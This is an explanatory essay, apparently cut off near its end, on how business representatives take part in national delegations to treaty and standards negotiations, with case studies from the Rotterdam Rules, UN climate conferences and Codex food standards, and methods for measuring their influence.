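# Business representatives on government delegations in international AI negotiations

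## Where business people sit in an international negotiation

An international negotiation is a meeting, or more often a long series of meetings, at which governments try to agree on a text. Each government names a national delegation to represent it, made up mostly of diplomats and civil servants. Governments have also long included staff from companies and trade associations, especially on technical subjects. Other business people follow the talks from seats of their own or from home. Governments now also negotiate about artificial intelligence, where the firms that build the most capable systems have knowledge that officials need and stand to gain or lose a good deal from the result.

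No general rule of international law governs the practice. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the standard rules for how states make treaties, has no provision on companies or other non-state participants, as the legal scholar Melissa Durkee pointed out in *The Business Of Treaties* (2016). Governments and international organisations make their own arrangements case by case.

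Arguments about business influence tend to mix up three claims that need different evidence: that business was present, that a government's negotiating position (what it asked for or refused) changed, and that the agreed text changed. A list of names can establish the first claim, but a company can sit through years of talks and change nothing. It can also persuade its own government and then have every other government refuse.

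### Who appoints a delegation and who instructs it

A state tells other states who may act for it through a document called "full powers". The Vienna Convention, reproduced by Open Casebook, defines this as a document from the competent authority designating someone to negotiate, adopt or authenticate a treaty text, or to express the state's consent to it. A ministry, usually the foreign ministry, picks the team. The United States is a convenient example because it has published its rules, though other governments arrange things differently.

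The State Department alone accredits American delegates. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Policy Governing the Selection of United States Delegations to Multilateral International Conferences* (1976), which adopted the State Department's rules, requires each delegate to be indispensable to the work. Once accredited, a delegate represents the United States, not an agency or employer. Companies are supposed to make nearly all their contributions before the delegation leaves, and helping to write its instructions does not entitle anyone to a seat.

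Practice has been looser. The U.S. State Department's *Participation of Private-Sector Representatives on U.S. Delegations* (1996) lists four officials and eleven private-sector advisers, including staff of AT&T, IBM and MCI, on the team for a 1995 telecommunications standards meeting in Geneva. The team for the UN climate talks in New York two weeks later included officials and congressional staff but no private-sector advisers.

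The head of a delegation speaks for the country and decides, within the government's instructions, when to accept proposed wording. Alternates stand in for the head, and delegates may cover particular committees. Advisers supply facts and draft text, and normally address the meeting only if the head lets them.

Government negotiators work under tight instructions from the capital. The U.S. State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006) requires officials to get written authority before they open talks on a treaty or other significant agreement, or even explore the idea with another government. The request goes to the Secretary of State or an authorised officer after the department's lawyers and the other agencies concerned have cleared it, and it must state what opportunity the public will have to comment. Authority to negotiate does not include approval of the text or authority to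 sign. Negotiators may not present as American policy anything that goes beyond their instructions, and they must clear substantive changes to the draft before they finally agree to them. A head of delegation who likes an adviser's idea may therefore still have to ask Washington. A company has a better chance of changing the government's position on a major issue in the capital than in the conference room, where it can mostly hope to affect wording and detail.

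### One clause, from first proposal to adopted text

The Rotterdam Rules are a UN convention on contracts for carrying goods by sea. Governments negotiated them between 2002 and 2008 in a working group of UNCITRAL, the UN commission on trade law. Article 80 covers "volume contracts", in which a shipper (the firm whose goods travel) commits a set quantity of cargo to a carrier over a series of voyages. Conventions on sea cargo usually forbid contracts that cut the carrier's responsibilities below a fixed minimum. Mukherjee and Basu Bal (2018), in *Analysis of the Volume Contract Concept*, explain that Article 80 lets the parties to a volume contract agree to more or less responsibility than the rules set, subject to safeguards.

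Businesses started work before any government had instructions to give. In September 2001 the National Industrial Transportation League, an American association of about 700 companies, most of them shippers, agreed on cargo liability terms with the World Shipping Council, which represents the ocean carriers. According to Durkee, the two agreed to promote those terms through UNCITRAL and through the Comité Maritime International, a private body of maritime lawyers and shipping interests that was then preparing a first draft. The League attended the Comité's meetings in London and Madrid that year, and the Comité's text became the working group's starting point. At this stage a company can decide what the first draft contains, and everyone else then has to argue for changes.

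The United States then had to settle its position for the first session in April. FreightWaves' *State to Review CMI's COGSA Draft* announced that a State Department study group would meet in Washington in January to review the draft and help the government do so. The group met again before a later session in Vienna, and FreightWaves' *UNCITRAL study group to meet Sept. 4 in Washington* announced that meeting as public. Companies can comment on the instructions at this stage, and so can their critics if they attend.

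Business representatives can also take part in drafting. The League advised the US delegation at every negotiating session from spring 2002 to spring 2008, and the World Shipping Council was also on the delegation. A business delegate can hand wording to the head of delegation, explain how a rival proposal would work on a loading dock, and talk to other delegations in the corridor. UNCITRAL records a debate on "Ocean Liner Service Agreements" in one of its reports, under the heading of freedom of contract.

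UNCITRAL works by consensus, so a text passes if no participant formally objects. A proposal's backers therefore have to satisfy the doubters, and a company that dislikes the proposal needs only one or two governments willing to keep objecting. The final clause has the kind of conditions one would expect from such bargaining. The contract must state prominently that it departs from the convention, the shipper must have the chance to contract on the convention's ordinary terms, and the carrier may not include the departure in a standard bill of lading. The parties cannot change some duties, such as the carrier's duty to take care that the ship is seaworthy.

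After the UN General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2008, lobbying shifted to ratification. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and this one needs twenty ratifications to enter into force. Durkee counted three in 2016. The Comité Maritime International's *Rotterdam Rules Booklet* (2023) announced a standing committee to press governments to ratify.

Business representatives were certainly present at the negotiation, but it is unclear how much they influenced Article 80. The text resembles American commercial practice, and Mukherjee and Basu Bal cautiously conclude that this practice "would appear" to have influenced it. However, American shipping law had recognised the kind of contract Article 80 covers since 1984, so the US government had its own reason to want the clause, whether or not trade associations were on its delegation. The World Shipping Council has boasted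 that the convention contains most of what it had agreed with the League, and Durkee infers considerable influence from that. But the Council has an interest in claiming influence, and agreement between an industry and its government does not show which persuaded the other. Showing that business changed the government's position would require evidence of that position from before and after the Council's pact with the League.

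### Five places a business person can occupy

A **business delegate** is a member of a national delegation whom a company or trade association employs or pays to represent it. UNCITRAL's *List of Participants* (2004), from a Rotterdam Rules session in New York, shows an American delegation of three officials and ten outside advisers. Three of the advisers worked for trade associations: the League, the World Shipping Council and the truckers' association. Six came from law firms and one was a professor. The list names the firms but not their clients, so it doesn't show how many of the six lawyers were also business delegates. Denmark brought an adviser from its shipowners' association. France, Japan and Sweden each sent a single legal academic.

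A **cleared adviser** is a private person who stays in their home country and whom the government allows to read confidential negotiating texts and comment on them. The arrangement is best known from American trade policy. A section of the U.S. Code, *Information and advice from private and public sectors*, requires the president to seek advice from the private sector on objectives and bargaining positions before entering into a trade agreement.

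An **observer** is an organisation that attends in its own name. The UN accredits only non-profit bodies as observers, so companies attend through associations. At the 2004 session, the Transportation Intermediaries Association sent ten people, including staff of FedEx and UPS, which was more than most national delegations had. The climate and ozone agreements are more open and admit any body "qualified" in the subject. The International Labour Organization goes furthest, making employers and unions formal members of its lawmaking process.

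An **industry-origin official** is a government official or appointed adviser who came from the regulated industry or keeps a financial tie to it. A participant list usually gives only this official's government title. An **accompanying executive** is a company head who travels with a leader, or is hosted by one, during talks but is not a negotiator. This executive may not appear on the list.

| Place | Can see | Can say | Can decide |
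|---|---|---|---|
| Business delegate | Delegation papers and closed sessions, as far as the head allows | Advice to the head; speaks for the country only with permission | Nothing alone |
| Cleared adviser | Confidential drafts, under a duty of secrecy | Comments to the adviser's own government | Nothing |
| Observer | Open sessions and circulated documents | Statements in its own name, when the chair permits | Nothing, except at the labour organisation |
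| Industry-origin official | Whatever the post requires, often the instructions themselves | The government's view | Whatever the post allows |
| Accompanying executive | What a leader or host chooses to share | Private conversation with leaders and ministers | Nothing formally |

Formal rank is a poor guide to influence. An executive with no standing in the talks may have influence with the one person who can overrule the delegation's instructions, while an accredited business delegate may spend two weeks taking notes. The same interest can also be represented in several places at once. The International Chamber of Commerce, an observer, gave UNCITRAL a set of objectives at the start of the Rotterdam talks. The League and the World Shipping Council were both advising the American delegation, and the League said the two had backed those objectives throughout (MHL News, *international chamber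 commerce supports logistics agenda*). Counting only business delegates would therefore miss part of the business effort to influence the talks, but treating every badge holder as a separate voice would exaggerate it.

### Two accounts of why governments seat business

On the information account, governments seat business delegates because they need knowledge that firms hold. Durkee's strongest example is the Cape Town Convention of 2001, which makes it easier to finance aircraft and other equipment that moves between countries. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts private-law treaties, began by sending a questionnaire to about a thousand firms and banks to find out whether a problem existed. Airbus and Boeing set up a working group that wrote detailed drafts, including the technical definitions of aircraft and engines. The general counsel of the airlines' association then broke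 a deadlock over the treaty's structure by proposing a general convention and, for each kind of equipment, a separate protocol that could override it. Industry also paid for lawyers and helped South Africa pay for the conference. By late 2015 the treaty had 68 parties.

That record is impressive, but much of the testimony comes from people inside the project. For example, Durkee relies on an interview with the secretary general of the manufacturers' working group when she reports that industry acted as a neutral go-between for countries with different legal traditions.

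Another explanation for these seats is capture, the steering of public decisions towards a regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. On this view, firms get in because they have money at stake and access to officials, and they use the seat to shift costs onto people who are absent. Durkee adds that lobbying laws and elections constrain a company's dealings with its own government, but a large firm can also lobby foreign governments and deal directly with international bodies, where those checks are weak.

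Who gets a seat often won't show whether governments want information or have been captured by business, because the firm that knows most is commonly the one with most to lose. Still, the two explanations lead to some different expectations. If governments want information, they should seat business mainly on technical subjects, draw on rival interests, and need fewer outsiders as their own staff become expert. If capture is at work, the seats should go to the best-connected firms, stay with them after officials have learned the subject, and leave out whoever would bear the burden. Seating business for information should lead to changes such as clearer definitions and workable procedures that a disinterested expert would also recommend, whereas capture should lead to exemptions, lighter duties or liability moved onto others.

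Article 80 fits neither account neatly. The European Shippers' Council (2009) complained that the convention favoured carriers and removed many protections for shippers, especially under volume contracts. This suggests capture by the carriers, but the League, whose members are mainly shippers, was also on the American delegation and defended the clause on the ground that its members had long used such contracts at home. By the League's account, the European shippers joined the negotiations only at the very end. So business representatives with rival interests did have seats, but they were American. Durkee offers the hypothesis, still to be tested, that business input does most good where commercial and public interests largely coincide, as in aircraft finance, and carries most risk where a treaty exists to restrain business for the public's sake.

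### The AI forums that count as negotiations

Four kinds of AI forum count here, and they differ in whether the result binds anyone:

- **Treaties** bind the states that ratify them, once they are in force.
- **Technical standards** are voluntary in themselves, but a law, contract or treaty can give them force.
- **Summit and G20 texts** are political commitments without legal force.
- **Bilateral talks**, such as those between the United States and China, bind only if the two governments conclude an agreement that they intend to be binding.

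The second kind can produce voluntary texts that acquire legal weight. Under a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety, a country that follows the recognised international standards is presumed to have met its treaty obligations. The main body that sets those standards is Codex, the UN commission in which governments agree international food standards, so Durkee's description of them as the work of private actors is not quite right. The commission explains in *Does industry have a strong say in Codex?* that governments nominate the delegations, which take the final decisions, while more than 160 international non-governmental organisations, for consumers as well as industry, may attend as observers. Other standards bodies are private organisations, where a country's representative can also be a company's employee. A section of the U.S. Code, *Representation of United States interests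 before international standards organizations*, provides for private persons to represent American interests.

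## Identifying business delegates and testing their effect

The UN climate talks are the best-measured case of business people on national delegations. Governments have held these annual conferences, known as COPs, since 1995. The secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) publishes attendance lists, which political scientists have studied for years. Their methods can be applied to any body that publishes such lists, including Codex.

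An investigator can establish who was present by obtaining the delegation lists, coding each delegate's affiliation and choosing a denominator for calculating the business share. Testing the business delegates' effect also requires comparing what the government wanted beforehand and what the firms were asking for with the government's later position and the agreed text.

### Which list to use

As a conference opens, the UNFCCC secretariat publishes a provisional list of people who registered, such as the *Provisional list of registered participants* (2025) for COP30 in Belém. Its final figures, published afterwards, count the people who collected a badge at the venue. According to Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026), 92,934 people registered to attend COP31 in Antalya in person. That provisionally makes it the largest COP ever, but the figure of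 more than 80,000 for COP28 in Dubai, the next largest, is a final one, and COP31's final figure may turn out to be lower.

Governments also issue more than one type of badge. For COP31, Carbon Brief counted 18,812 people with party badges, who make up the national delegations proper. A "party" is a state (or the European Union) that has ratified the convention. Another 16,726 people had overflow badges, which governments and observers give to extra people. Most of these people came from governments, and counting those who did brings the total number of party representatives to more than 34,000. The host, Turkey, registered more than 14,000 guests in a separate category, which had only about 1,000 people on the previous year's provisional list.

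The lists have also changed. Countries used to bring thousands of overflow participants whose names never appeared. The UN began to publish fuller lists at COP28 in 2023, which makes historical comparisons tricky, as Arab News' *Fossil fuel lobbyists out in force at Amazon climate talks* points out. An oil company employee who attended on an overflow badge would be missing from the 2019 lists but named in a public spreadsheet in 2024. A rise in business delegates between those two years could come entirely from better record-keeping, so a long series should either count only party badges or start in 2023.

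Princeton University's *UNFCCC-Attendance-Data* catalogues a public dataset that covers more than thirty years of climate meetings and gives each person's delegation, job title, division and affiliation. Researchers therefore don't need to retype the names, but they still have to decide what the affiliations mean, which is harder.

### Coding affiliations

*Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations* (Klöck and Castro, 2022) describes a workable way to classify delegates. Klöck and Castro copied the names, titles and affiliations of government delegates at 54 climate meetings between 1995 and 2019 into a database, then corrected the names by hand, because the same person can appear as "Paula Castro" at one meeting and "Paula Monica Castro Pareja" at the next. A program sorted people by affiliation into government, diplomatic staff, universities, NGOs, outside advisers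 from consultancies and think tanks, and the private sector. The researchers also tried to identify security staff, translators, spouses and others who play no part in negotiating. They classified anyone they could not place as "other".

Canada's delegation to the first COP in 1995 had 27 members. Böhmelt (2012), in *A closer look at the information provision rationale*, coded four of them as non-governmental. Two came from environmental groups, the Sierra Club of Canada and the Pembina Institute. The other two were business delegates, from the Canadian Association of Petroleum Producers and the Canadian Electrical Association.

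Many delegates are harder to classify, and the investigator has to write down a rule for them before counting. For example, staff of Petrobras, a majority state-owned Brazilian oil company, attended COP28 and COP29 on Brazil's delegation, according to Transparency International's *Climate Summit or Industry Trade Fair?*. Klöck and Castro count government-owned enterprises as private sector, whereas Böhmelt leaves out non-governmental bodies that the state funds or controls. A Petrobras employee would therefore be a business delegate in the first dataset but might not be one in the second. The first rule seems better for judging influence, because a state oil company still has a commercial interest in selling oil, but a separate column for state ownership would let readers apply the other rule.

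Classifying business delegates by country can also mislead. The New Republic reported that Mauritania's delegation in 2022 included Bernard Looney, then chief executive of BP, which has major investments there. A dataset that recorded only the delegation's country would count him as a representative of Mauritanian business, so it also needs to record the employer's home country.

One company's staff can also attend in different capacities. Staff of the Brazilian meat company JBS were on Brazil's delegation at COP28 and COP29, and JBS staff have also attended COPs as observers through trade associations such as the North American Meat Institute. The investigator has to decide whether to count people or firms. Consultants are even harder to classify when they appear without their clients' names, as the lawyers on the American team at UNCITRAL did. Klöck and Castro's "outside adviser" category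 could therefore contain some business delegates.

The number of business delegates identified also depends on which industries are included. Transparency International's *COP Talks*, published in September 2026, identified 63 people with fossil fuel links on the COP30 delegations of nine EU member states. Most worked for utilities, finance or infrastructure firms rather than as oil and gas executives, so a search for the big oil companies' names would have found few of them.

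### Hidden employers and government badges

Coding delegates as business representatives depends on their disclosing whom they work for, and many do not. At COP30, 54% of participants in national delegations either withheld their affiliation or chose a vague category such as "guest" or "other", according to a Transparency International count reported by Arab News. For COP31, the organisation found that 19% had not disclosed their relationship with the delegation, according to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable because the first includes vague answers as well as refusals, and Transparency International said that the COP31 result showed little improvement.

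Some delegates don't give a useful answer about their employer, so a count of business delegates should include a lower and an upper bound. In a hypothetical delegation of 100 people, if 5 list a company as their employer and 19 give no useful answer, the share of business delegates is between 5% and 24%. Excluding the 19 gives about 6%, but this assumes that they are as likely to work for companies as the people who name their employers. People with an awkward employer have more reason to leave it out, so the true share is probably higher than 6%, though there is no way to tell by how much.

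According to Transparency International, people with overflow badges officially belong to the state's delegation but can't speak for the country, and the badge doesn't show which company they work for. The European Commission had excluded people with fossil fuel interests from its own COP30 delegation, but the 63 people in the nine national delegations still got in because governments had overflow badges to give. Excluding media and support staff, business representatives made up nearly 60% of the non-state delegates whom the EU and its members accredited.

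Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) shows the size of this effect. The coalition, which campaigns to restrict industry's access to the talks, searched the provisional list for companies and associations whose lobbying it regards as obstructive or badly out of line with climate policy. It found 31 of their people on official negotiating delegations, 222 on government overflow badges, 203 with NGOs and 45 among the host's guests. Governments therefore brought 31 of these people if an investigator counts only negotiating delegations, 253 if overflow badges are included, and 298 if the host's guests are also included.

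It is best to publish the groups separately because their access differs. A party badge gives the most access. DeSmog's *Mapped* explains that it lets a company's representative into negotiations to follow what is going on, and Inside Climate News' *The Fossil Fuel Industry Continues to Exert Undue Influence Over COP29* adds that lobbyists on national delegations can comment directly on draft resolutions. Being a host's guest is much weaker evidence of access to the text. Governments also give badges to people who have nothing to do with business. Brazil passes some of its party badges to NGOs, so the size of its delegation doesn't show how much access companies have.

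### Choosing the denominator

Campaigners' counts of fossil fuel lobbyists show how much depends on the denominator. Kick Big Polluters Out found 2,456 at COP28, as The New Arab's *COP28* reported, and 1,773 at COP29, the figure in Global Witness' *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29*. For COP30 it found just over 1,600. Yet the coalition's press release, in allAfrica's *Fossil Fuel Lobbyists Flood COP30 Climate Talks in Brazil* (2025), announced the largest attendance share ever, because the lobbyists were one in every 25 attendees and their share had gone up by 12%. Fewer lobbyists came, to a smaller conference. (The COP31 release does not extend the series, since it counted organisations with poor lobbying records and not fossil fuel lobbyists in general.)

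Business delegates' share of all COP attendees is a poor measure of their influence, since most attendees never see a negotiating text. Their share of a delegation is a better measure, but delegations have grown. *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations* puts the average at six or seven delegates in 1995–1999 and 61 in 2015–2023. Many of the 61 are not negotiators. A lone business delegate would have been about 15% of the earlier delegation and under 2% of the later one, but might have had the same access to its head in both.

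For most purposes, the proportion of delegations with at least one business delegate is a more useful measure, because it counts each government's decision once and keeps a few huge delegations from dominating the result. Testing whether governments favour business over other outsiders requires a different denominator, which is all the organisations that might have got a seat.

### Which governments bring business

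*When does the structural power of business fade?* (Hanegraaff, 2023) uses that last comparison. Of the 3,734 business groups and NGOs that participated in UN climate conferences between 1997 and 2012, it compares the 804 that got onto national delegations with the 2,930 that came as observers. This takes into account the possibility that business people fill delegations only because so many of them attend.

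Business groups had more privileged access overall, but the advantage shrank, and sometimes vanished, in countries that were more developed, more democratic, less reliant on fossil fuels or more exposed to the effects of climate change. Dunn, Yu and colleagues analysed the side events at COPs from 2003 to 2023 and found a similar pattern for fossil fuel lobbyists, who gained access through business NGOs from developed countries and through the governments of developing ones.

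However, some environmental organisations, including Greenpeace, choose to be observers because they don't want to give up their independence by joining a government's team. Part of the advantage Hanegraaff found may therefore come from groups that never asked for a seat. The study also measures only access, not whether anyone used it to change a position.

Böhmelt's 2012 study directly tested the information account of why governments include outsiders in their delegations. He coded national delegations at the COPs from 1995 to 2004, counting anyone from an NGO, company, business association or similar body as non-governmental. Of the 1,750 delegations (one per country per conference), 24% included at least one such person.

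He reasoned that if governments included non-governmental members to get information, those with weak civil services should have been the most likely to do so, because they were less able to gather it themselves. He measured the quality of the civil service with a commercial rating of bureaucratic quality, from 0 to 4, and found the opposite. With a country's other characteristics held at average values, the probability of having a non-governmental member was about 16% at the bottom of the scale and about 37% at the top.

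His second prediction, that countries with the most at stake would include outsiders more often because they wanted more expertise, also failed. Members of the Alliance of Small Island States, whom rising seas threaten directly, had a probability of about 9% of including outsiders, against 27% for other countries. The probability was around 59% for the richest countries and around 10% for the poorest. Democracies did include outsiders more often, as he had predicted, but a further analysis showed that democracy helped to explain only whether a delegation included any, not how many. Böhmelt thought democracies might be following a habit of consultation or trying to win support for the result at home.

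These results weaken the information account but do not rule it out. The test assumes that outside expertise replaces what a civil service lacks, but a strong civil service may be better at using such expertise and therefore seek more of it. Böhmelt also suggests a financial explanation, which is that a poor country that can barely pay for its own officials to travel may be unable to pay for anyone else, even if they would be useful. A company could pay for its own delegates, which is one reason to look at business delegates separately.

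When Böhmelt did so, he found no clear pattern for business groups. Bureaucratic quality had a clear positive relationship with the number of environmental groups on a delegation (coefficient 0.60, standard error 0.12). For business groups, the coefficient was 0.37 with a standard error of 0.53, so the true effect could be strong in either direction. None of the other characteristics he tested predicted the number of business groups either, and he called the result for them inconclusive. The rise from 16% to 37% therefore describes outsiders in general, not business delegates in particular.

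### Recording positions and demands

Once the investigator knows who was on the delegation, the next job is to establish what the government and the firms each wanted. Castro, in *Interest group influence in multilateral environmental agreements*, set out a design for the climate talks that could serve as a template. She coded each government's position on specific topics by hand, from its written submissions and from summaries of what its delegates said in the sessions. She also coded what the interest groups wanted on the same topics, and how active they were in four channels:

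- membership of a national delegation
- attendance as an observer
- organising side events at the conference
- publishing studies on the topic

A regression then estimates how strongly each channel is associated with a government's position, controlling for factors such as its emissions, forest area and political leaning, and for the general prominence of the topic. Separating the channels is useful because a company with a seat on the delegation is also likely to hold side events and publish reports. An investigator who records only the seat will attribute the effects of those other activities to the seat.

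Castro studied governments' positions rather than the final text, because the text also depends on bargains across topics, which her model could not capture. She assumed that influence on positions would also affect what governments agreed. That assumption is risky where decisions need consensus, because a government can adopt a company's demand in full and later trade it away for something it wants more.

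The "before" record should date from before the company started lobbying on the topic, if papers from that time exist. If it comes from the opening day of the conference, a company that had already persuaded the ministry at home will seem to have changed nothing.

Identifying what firms want requires equal care, because their slogans are a poor guide. Transparency International and InfluenceMap, which scores companies' climate lobbying, examined 466 companies and industry associations that attended COP28 or COP29. A third had expressed support for climate action in line with the science. Only 27% clearly supported moving away from fossil fuels, while 41% took positions that did not support transition policies and 32% were ambiguous. Among those that lobbied hardest on the energy transition, 54% were opposed. BP, Shell and Petrobras were among the companies that backed climate action in principle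 but opposed the policies needed to achieve it. An investigator should record what a company asked for on the clause in question, ideally in its own wording, rather than its general statements.

Those records make it possible to compare changes in the government's position with changes in the text. If the government moved towards the firm's position but the text did not, the firm changed at most a negotiating position. If the text changed in the firm's favour but the government had wanted that change all along, the business delegate may have contributed nothing. If both moved towards the firm's position, the firm may have had influence. A before-and-after comparison will show no effect when a company that prefers the status quo succeeds in blocking change. Detecting this requires a comparison with what similar governments did without a business delegate.

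### The selection problem and matching

Finding similar governments to compare is hard because those that seat business delegates already differ from those that do not, which is known as the selection problem. In Böhmelt's 2012 data, governments that brought outsiders of any kind tended to be rich and populous, with strong civil services, and were seldom small islands. Each of these traits could affect what a country wants from a climate agreement, so a simple comparison would attribute to the delegates differences that the traits may have caused.

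Shared preferences make the effect of business delegates harder to test. A government may pick firms that already agree with it, and firms may focus on governments that are already sympathetic to them. In either case, the government and the firms will want the same thing even though neither has persuaded the other.

Matching is one way to reduce the problem. The steps are these:

1. Define the treatment, for instance having at least one business delegate, and the outcome, for instance backing a particular clause.
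2. List the traits that could affect both, such as income, population, type of government, dependence on the industry and earlier position on the topic. They must date from before the delegate's appointment, or they may themselves be results of it.
3. For each delegation with a business delegate, find the most similar one without. Drop any that have no reasonable match.
4. Check that the two groups now look alike on average, and improve the matches if they don't.
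5. Compare the outcomes.

Let Y(i) be 1 if delegation i backs the clause and 0 otherwise, and let Y(m) be defined the same way for its match. The estimated effect is the average of Y(i) − Y(m) over all delegations that have a business delegate. This estimate applies to countries that seat business people on their delegations, and may not hold for countries that never have.

In an invented example, 40 delegations attend a conference and 10 of them have a business delegate. Six of those 10 back a clause that business wants, and so do 12 of the other 30. The investigator then picks the 10 states among those 30 that most resemble the first group, and finds that 5 back the clause.

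| Invented example | Delegations | Back the clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a business delegate | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| All others | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Matched others | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Matching similar countries reduces the gap from 20 percentage points to 10, so half of it came from comparing unlike countries. The remaining gap is a difference of one delegation, which chance could easily produce. Eleven of the 20 matched delegations back the clause, and because 11 is odd, the two groups can't have equal numbers of supporters. Even if business delegates made no difference, their group would come out ahead half the time. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 33 points against the clause to 53 points in favour.

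A larger conference would not solve this. An investigator would need nearly 400 delegations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 50% and 60% at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the climate convention has fewer than 200 parties. Researchers therefore pool many conferences, but a country that opposed a clause last year will probably oppose it this year, so ten years of one country's delegations provide much less information than ten separate countries would. Matching also works only on measured traits. If the 10 governments in the example had privately decided to back the clause before they invited anyone, the business delegates would not have caused the remaining gap, however large the sample.

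### Did business delegates make climate policy greener?

*Civil society lobbying and countries' climate change policies* (Böhmelt, 2013) is the most direct test of business influence in climate talks. Böhmelt argued that earlier studies had ignored that the states which let outside groups onto their delegations were unlikely to be a random sample. He added that a delegation's agreement with a group's wishes is no evidence that the group caused it. He used matching to form sets of "most similar" cases that differed only in whether such groups were lobbying.

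Business groups appeared to have a causal effect on states' policies, but environmental groups and non-governmental groups as a whole did not. Surprisingly, business groups seemed to have pushed states towards more environmentally friendly policies. Böhmelt had written a year earlier that business lobbies generally prefer less environmental regulation, and most campaigners against corporate access to the talks would agree.

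The finding counts against the idea that a business delegate always pushes a government towards weaker rules. It is less certain that business delegates caused the greener policies. A government that has already decided to build up its wind industry has good reason both to put turbine makers on its delegation and to ask for deeper emission cuts. If it were matched with a country that had the same income, population and political system but no such plan, the difference in their policies would be wrongly attributed to the turbine makers. To rule this out, an investigator would have to match on governments' earlier climate positions and on the make-up of their energy industries.

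The category "business" is also very broad. A solar manufacturer, a carbon trader and a coal company want different things from a climate treaty, so business delegates can make governments' positions greener on average even if those from coal companies push hard in the opposite direction. Such an average doesn't show that seating an oil company makes a government greener.

The absence of an effect for environmental groups also has more than one possible explanation. The groups may lack influence, or the governments that seat them may mostly agree with them already, which leaves little to change. Böhmelt advised environmental groups to look for the states most receptive to their views. That makes sense if the groups lack influence, but much less sense if they have been working with governments that already agreed with them.

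Lastly, the outcome he measures is what states did, so the study supports a claim about governments' policies but cannot show that business delegates changed what the conference agreed.

### Following one clause through the documents

Matching requires many governments to compare, so it cannot be used to study talks between two of them, such as the United States and China, or to find out who was behind one sentence in a treaty. For these, researchers use process tracing, in which they work through a single case in order and check whether each step in the supposed chain of influence left the evidence one would expect.

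If a company changed a clause through its own government, it should have made its demand before the government changed its mind, and the two should have been in contact in between. The government should then have proposed something close to the demand, and other governments should have accepted that proposal, or something like it, in a later draft. The claim is much weaker if any of these steps did not happen, and it gains only a little support if most of them did, because events often happen in this order by coincidence. Stronger evidence would be a company's odd phrase or mistaken cross-reference that reappears in the government's proposal, or an internal memo that gives the company's argument as the reason for a change of instructions.

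The investigator has to run the same checks on the rival explanations. For the volume-contract clause in the Rotterdam Rules, if American negotiators had instructions to seek the clause before the trade associations made their pact, that would be strong evidence that the government wanted it anyway. If their instructions were to oppose it, and the government then reversed its position and cited the pact, that would be strong evidence of the associations' influence. Interviews can fill gaps in the papers, but lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence to impress clients, and officials like to claim ideas as their own, so their accounts need support from documents of the time.

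Case studies can also examine influence on the agreed text more directly than the statistical work does. Lund (2013), in *Environmental diplomacy*, compared business and environmental groups in the negotiations on reforming the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol that gave tradable credits to emission-cutting projects in developing countries. The factors that earlier research had linked to influence mostly favoured business, and she cautiously concluded that business seemed to have had more influence on the outcome. Her comparison covers business and environmental organisations generally, so it does not isolate the effect of a seat on a delegation.

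Lund's conclusion and Böhmelt's finding of greener policies could both be right. A firm that sells carbon credits has reason to want a strong climate agreement, which creates demand for credits, and easy rules on which projects earn them. A score for the overall greenness of a country's policy would reflect pressure for a strong agreement, but pressure for easy rules would show up only in the rules of the scheme.

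## Evidence from food standards

Codex publishes its attendance lists and many of the written comments that governments and observers submit on drafts. Researchers can therefore sometimes trace a disputed clause from an industry request, through the governments that took the same side, to the agreed wording. They have done this most fully for a standard on baby formula and for guidelines on front-of-pack nutrition labels.

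### How Codex writes a standard

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up Codex in 1963 to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade. Its members are 188 countries and the European Union. Specialist committees draft each text, and the full commission makes the final decision on it. *What You Don't Know About the Codex Can Hurt You* (Russ, Baker and colleagues, 2021) counts ten committees on general subjects such as labelling, four on particular commodities and six for regions.

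A text usually starts as a discussion paper from one or more governments. The committee passes it to an electronic working group, which a few governments chair and observers can join. The commission also has to approve the new work. The committee then argues over successive drafts at its meetings until one is ready to send up for adoption. The working groups do much of the detailed drafting, but Russ and colleagues found that outsiders could not see any of the deliberations of the group on baby formula.

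Each member has one vote, but chairs look for consensus and call a vote only when that fails. Observers have no vote. According to *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021), anyone on a delegation, including someone from industry, may cast the country's vote when standing in for its representative.

### The legal weight of a voluntary standard

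Before 1995, a country could ignore a Codex standard with little consequence. That year, the World Trade Organization (WTO) was established, along with its Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement). *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius* (Klotz, 2018) quotes the two provisions that changed Codex's status. Article 3 requires WTO members to base their food safety measures on international standards where these exist. Annex A defines "international standards" for food safety as those of Codex.

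Countries still don't have to adopt Codex standards. But a country that follows one has a legal presumption in its favour, while a country that goes further may have to give scientific grounds if an exporting country complains. Thow, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling*, describe the effect as turning a floor into something more like a ceiling. Codex presents its standards as a base for stricter national rules, but the trade agreements make stricter rules riskier to adopt.

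Annex A covers additives, pesticide and veterinary drug residues, contaminants, testing methods and hygiene. It does not mention nutrition labels, which fall mainly under another WTO treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. That treaty refers to international standards without naming Codex, but Russ and colleagues report that WTO case law treats Codex texts as such standards. The legal link to Codex is therefore less direct for labels than for pesticide limits, where it is explicit.

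Russ and colleagues searched WTO records from 1995 to 2019 and found 245 occasions on which members questioned or objected to another country's rules on formula milk. None was part of a formal dispute, and more than half (135) concerned countries that were still applying to join the WTO.

Thailand weakened a bill to restrict the marketing of formula after such complaints. The United States and New Zealand questioned the bill in 2015, and Australia, the European Union and Canada later joined them. Over 20 months Thailand faced 21 interventions. Nearly all challenged either its scientific reasons or the bill's consistency with Codex standards. The law that Thailand then passed no longer banned advertising of products for young children, and it cut the maximum prison sentence from three years to one. The sequence suggests that foreign pressure worked, although formula companies may also have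 lobbied in Bangkok, which the WTO records would not show.

### Participation before and after 1995

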